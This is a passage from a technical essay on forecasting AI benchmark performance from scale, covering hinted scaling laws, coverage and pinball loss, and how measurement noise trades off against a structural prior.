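| Spline | 0.00400 | 0.00492 | 2.41% |
| Sigmoid | 0.00408 | 0.00493 | 2.21% |

Using compute clearly improved the forecasts. The more flexible spline had a slightly lower loss than the sigmoid but a slightly higher coverage error. These differences are too small to establish that the sigmoid is the better structure, but the spline's extra flexibility barely improved the forecasts.

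The coverage figures look more impressive than they are. A boundary at a perfect score of 100% would be useless, but it would contain every model and so have a coverage error of exactly 2%, lower than any method in the table. Its pinball loss would be about 0.012 for models that score 40% on average. Pinball loss is therefore more informative than coverage error, for the same reason that the log score and CRPS are more informative than interval coverage.

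On four of the six benchmarks, coverage stayed within 2 percentage points of the target from one period to the next. The main exception was MATH Lvl 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, on which newer models exceeded the old boundary too often. Zhang and colleagues then tested about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundaries again held on most benchmarks but failed on mathematics. In a separate fit, the attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data.

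A curve that depends only on compute can't represent that change, even if it fits one period well. A structured prior could let the boundary drift over time, and drift more for mathematics than for knowledge, but the forecaster would need a reason to expect that difference beforehand.

The rolling test also moves forward in time but not in compute. Zhang and colleagues scored models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, to avoid extrapolation. Their results therefore support the claim that a boundary can stay stable for a few months at familiar scales, but provide little evidence about a model trained with ten times the compute of any before it.

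### Lifting small models off the floor

Epoch AI's backtest failed where small models scored too poorly to reveal a trend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the test easier. It gives each model part of a correct solution and measures how accuracy changes with the amount of help.

They used three kinds of hint. *Truncation* shows the first part of the solution, *masking* shows all of it with some words hidden, and *logit mixing* combines the model's next-word scores with those of a stronger model that has the solution. They then fitted one law to every model and hint level:

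accuracy = max(floor, low + (high − low)·σ(β₁·c + β₂·H + β₃))

Here c is the logarithm of compute or of the number of parameters, and H is the hint level. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

In a simplified example, low and floor are zero, high is one, and two small models, the second with ten times the compute of the first, have values of −7 and −5.5 inside the brackets. Without hints, they would solve about one and four of 1,000 problems, too few to estimate the difference reliably. A hint that adds 5 to both values raises their accuracies to 12% and 38%. The difference of 1.5 per tenfold increase in compute is then easy to measure, and results at several hint levels show how much to subtract for the hint. A model with a hundred times the compute of the larger one would have a value of −2.5 and an accuracy of 7.6% on the original test.

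The example depends on the structural assumption that a hint adds the same amount for every model, much like the additive terms of the Chinchilla law. When van Adrichem and colleagues drew lines through combinations of scale and hint level with equal accuracy, the lines were roughly parallel, as the assumption requires.

The most detailed test used Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The largest model scored 25.9%. With logit mixing, the hinted law predicted this score to within 3 points from models trained with at most 10^20 operations. A sigmoid fitted to the same models without hints predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

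The median error across Delphi and several families of finished models was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. The average of the masking and truncation forecasts beat the ordinary sigmoid in 17 of 19 comparisons. With two small Qwen2.5 models, the ordinary sigmoid predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was 3 points off.

These comparisons involve at most five target models, so they are less independent than a reader might assume from their number. The main results also exclude cases where every model already scored above zero, and an ordinary curve should do better in those cases. On Delphi, masking alone forecast much too low and truncation alone much too high, so their average benefited from errors that happened to cancel. Logit mixing worked well on Delphi but forecast poorly for the finished families, where van Adrichem and colleagues used a larger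 member of the same family as the stronger model.

### When better measurement is worth more than a stronger prior

The ordinary sigmoid in these tests had no informative prior. A prior based on how steeply accuracy rises in other families would probably have ruled out a forecast near 100% from two models that could barely solve anything. So the results show that hints are better than an unconstrained fit, but not that they are better than a good prior.

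The weighted average from the section on prior strength helps with the comparison. If the measurements have a standard error of u and the structure an error of D, the best possible weighting gives an expected squared error of

u²·D² / (u² + D²)

The table gives the square root of this error.

| Noise u | Structure's error D | Combined error | With half the noise | With half the structure's error |
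|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.49 |

Better measurement helps most when the measurements are already at least as accurate as the structure. When they are much noisier, a modest improvement barely matters, because the best forecast relies on the structure anyway. Hints can still be valuable there because they make a large improvement, turning a few lucky successes into accuracies that a forecaster can measure well.

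The values in the last column require a more accurate structure. A stronger prior is not a substitute, because raising λ adds no information. If u and D are both 1, the best λ is 1. Raising it to 4 increases the error from 0.71 to 0.82 because the forecaster then trusts the structure more than its accuracy justifies. Once the prior strength is about right, only better data or a better theory can improve the forecast.

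Repeated runs also improve measurement. When Delphi had only one run at most levels of compute, the logit-mixing forecasts had an average error of 10.2 points. The error fell to 3.3 points after van Adrichem and colleagues trained more small models with different random seeds and added two levels of compute. A prior could have reduced the effect of an unlucky run but could not have shown which runs were unlucky.

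Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found a similar pattern across 30 benchmarks. They used smaller models to predict the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters, and measured noise by how much the large model's score fluctuated near the end of training. Noisier benchmarks had larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.65. Part of that relationship is unavoidable, because random fluctuations in the large model's score can't be predicted. Averaging the scores from several points in training reduced both the noise and the errors.

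A measurement can also act as a prior. To rank seven models that scored close to zero, van Adrichem and colleagues combined one hinted attempt per problem with a growing number of ordinary attempts. They gave the hinted score the weight of eight ordinary attempts, so its influence shrank as ordinary attempts were added. The hinted attempt alone ranked the models about as accurately as five or six ordinary attempts per problem. Like a structured prior, the hinted score is precise but may be biased.

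None of these improvements provides evidence about how models perform at scales above the largest run. If the curve breaks there, a hinted forecast will miss the break as an unhinted one would, but with a narrower interval. A forecaster should therefore improve the measurements when poor data obscure a trend within the available range, and widen the prior when it is unclear whether the trend will continue beyond that range.

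### The missing test of a hybrid

None of the tests on capability scores in this section evaluates a structured-prior hybrid. Epoch AI and the 2025 comparison of six methods tested parametric curves, which have the structure but no correction. Van Adrichem and colleagues used better data with a parametric curve. Zhang and colleagues came closest, because their spline includes the sigmoid as a special case, but they tested the two as competing methods. Their spline would have been a hybrid if they had given it a prior that favoured shapes close to the sigmoid.

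The evidence for hybrids and learned priors comes from other data, mainly model ladders and training curves. NSL-PFN, from *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, used such data, as did NeuNeu and the Gaussian processes of Schram and colleagues and of Wesanekar and colleagues. Each forecaster had many related curves or a large part of the run being forecast. No published backtest appears to compare a hybrid with its structure alone, a flexible fit and a straight line on frontier capability.

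Such a test would have limited power. Suppose the hybrid's CRPS is on average 0.1 doublings better than the straight line's, and the difference varies between forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.3. Detecting that average difference with 80% power would take about 70 independent forecasts. The time-horizon series allows perhaps five separate one-year forecasts, enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 doublings at best. A hybrid that uses training compute would have even less data, because Costa found only seven systems with both a public compute estimate and a METR horizon. Adding other measures helps less than it seems, since METR alone supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's collection.

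Holding out the largest runs on model ladders would provide more evidence about extrapolation in scale, but not in time. Forecasters could also publish a hybrid and its three alternatives now, with every setting fixed, and score them as new systems appear. That would remove hindsight from the test, but forecasters would have to wait two years to score a two-year forecast.
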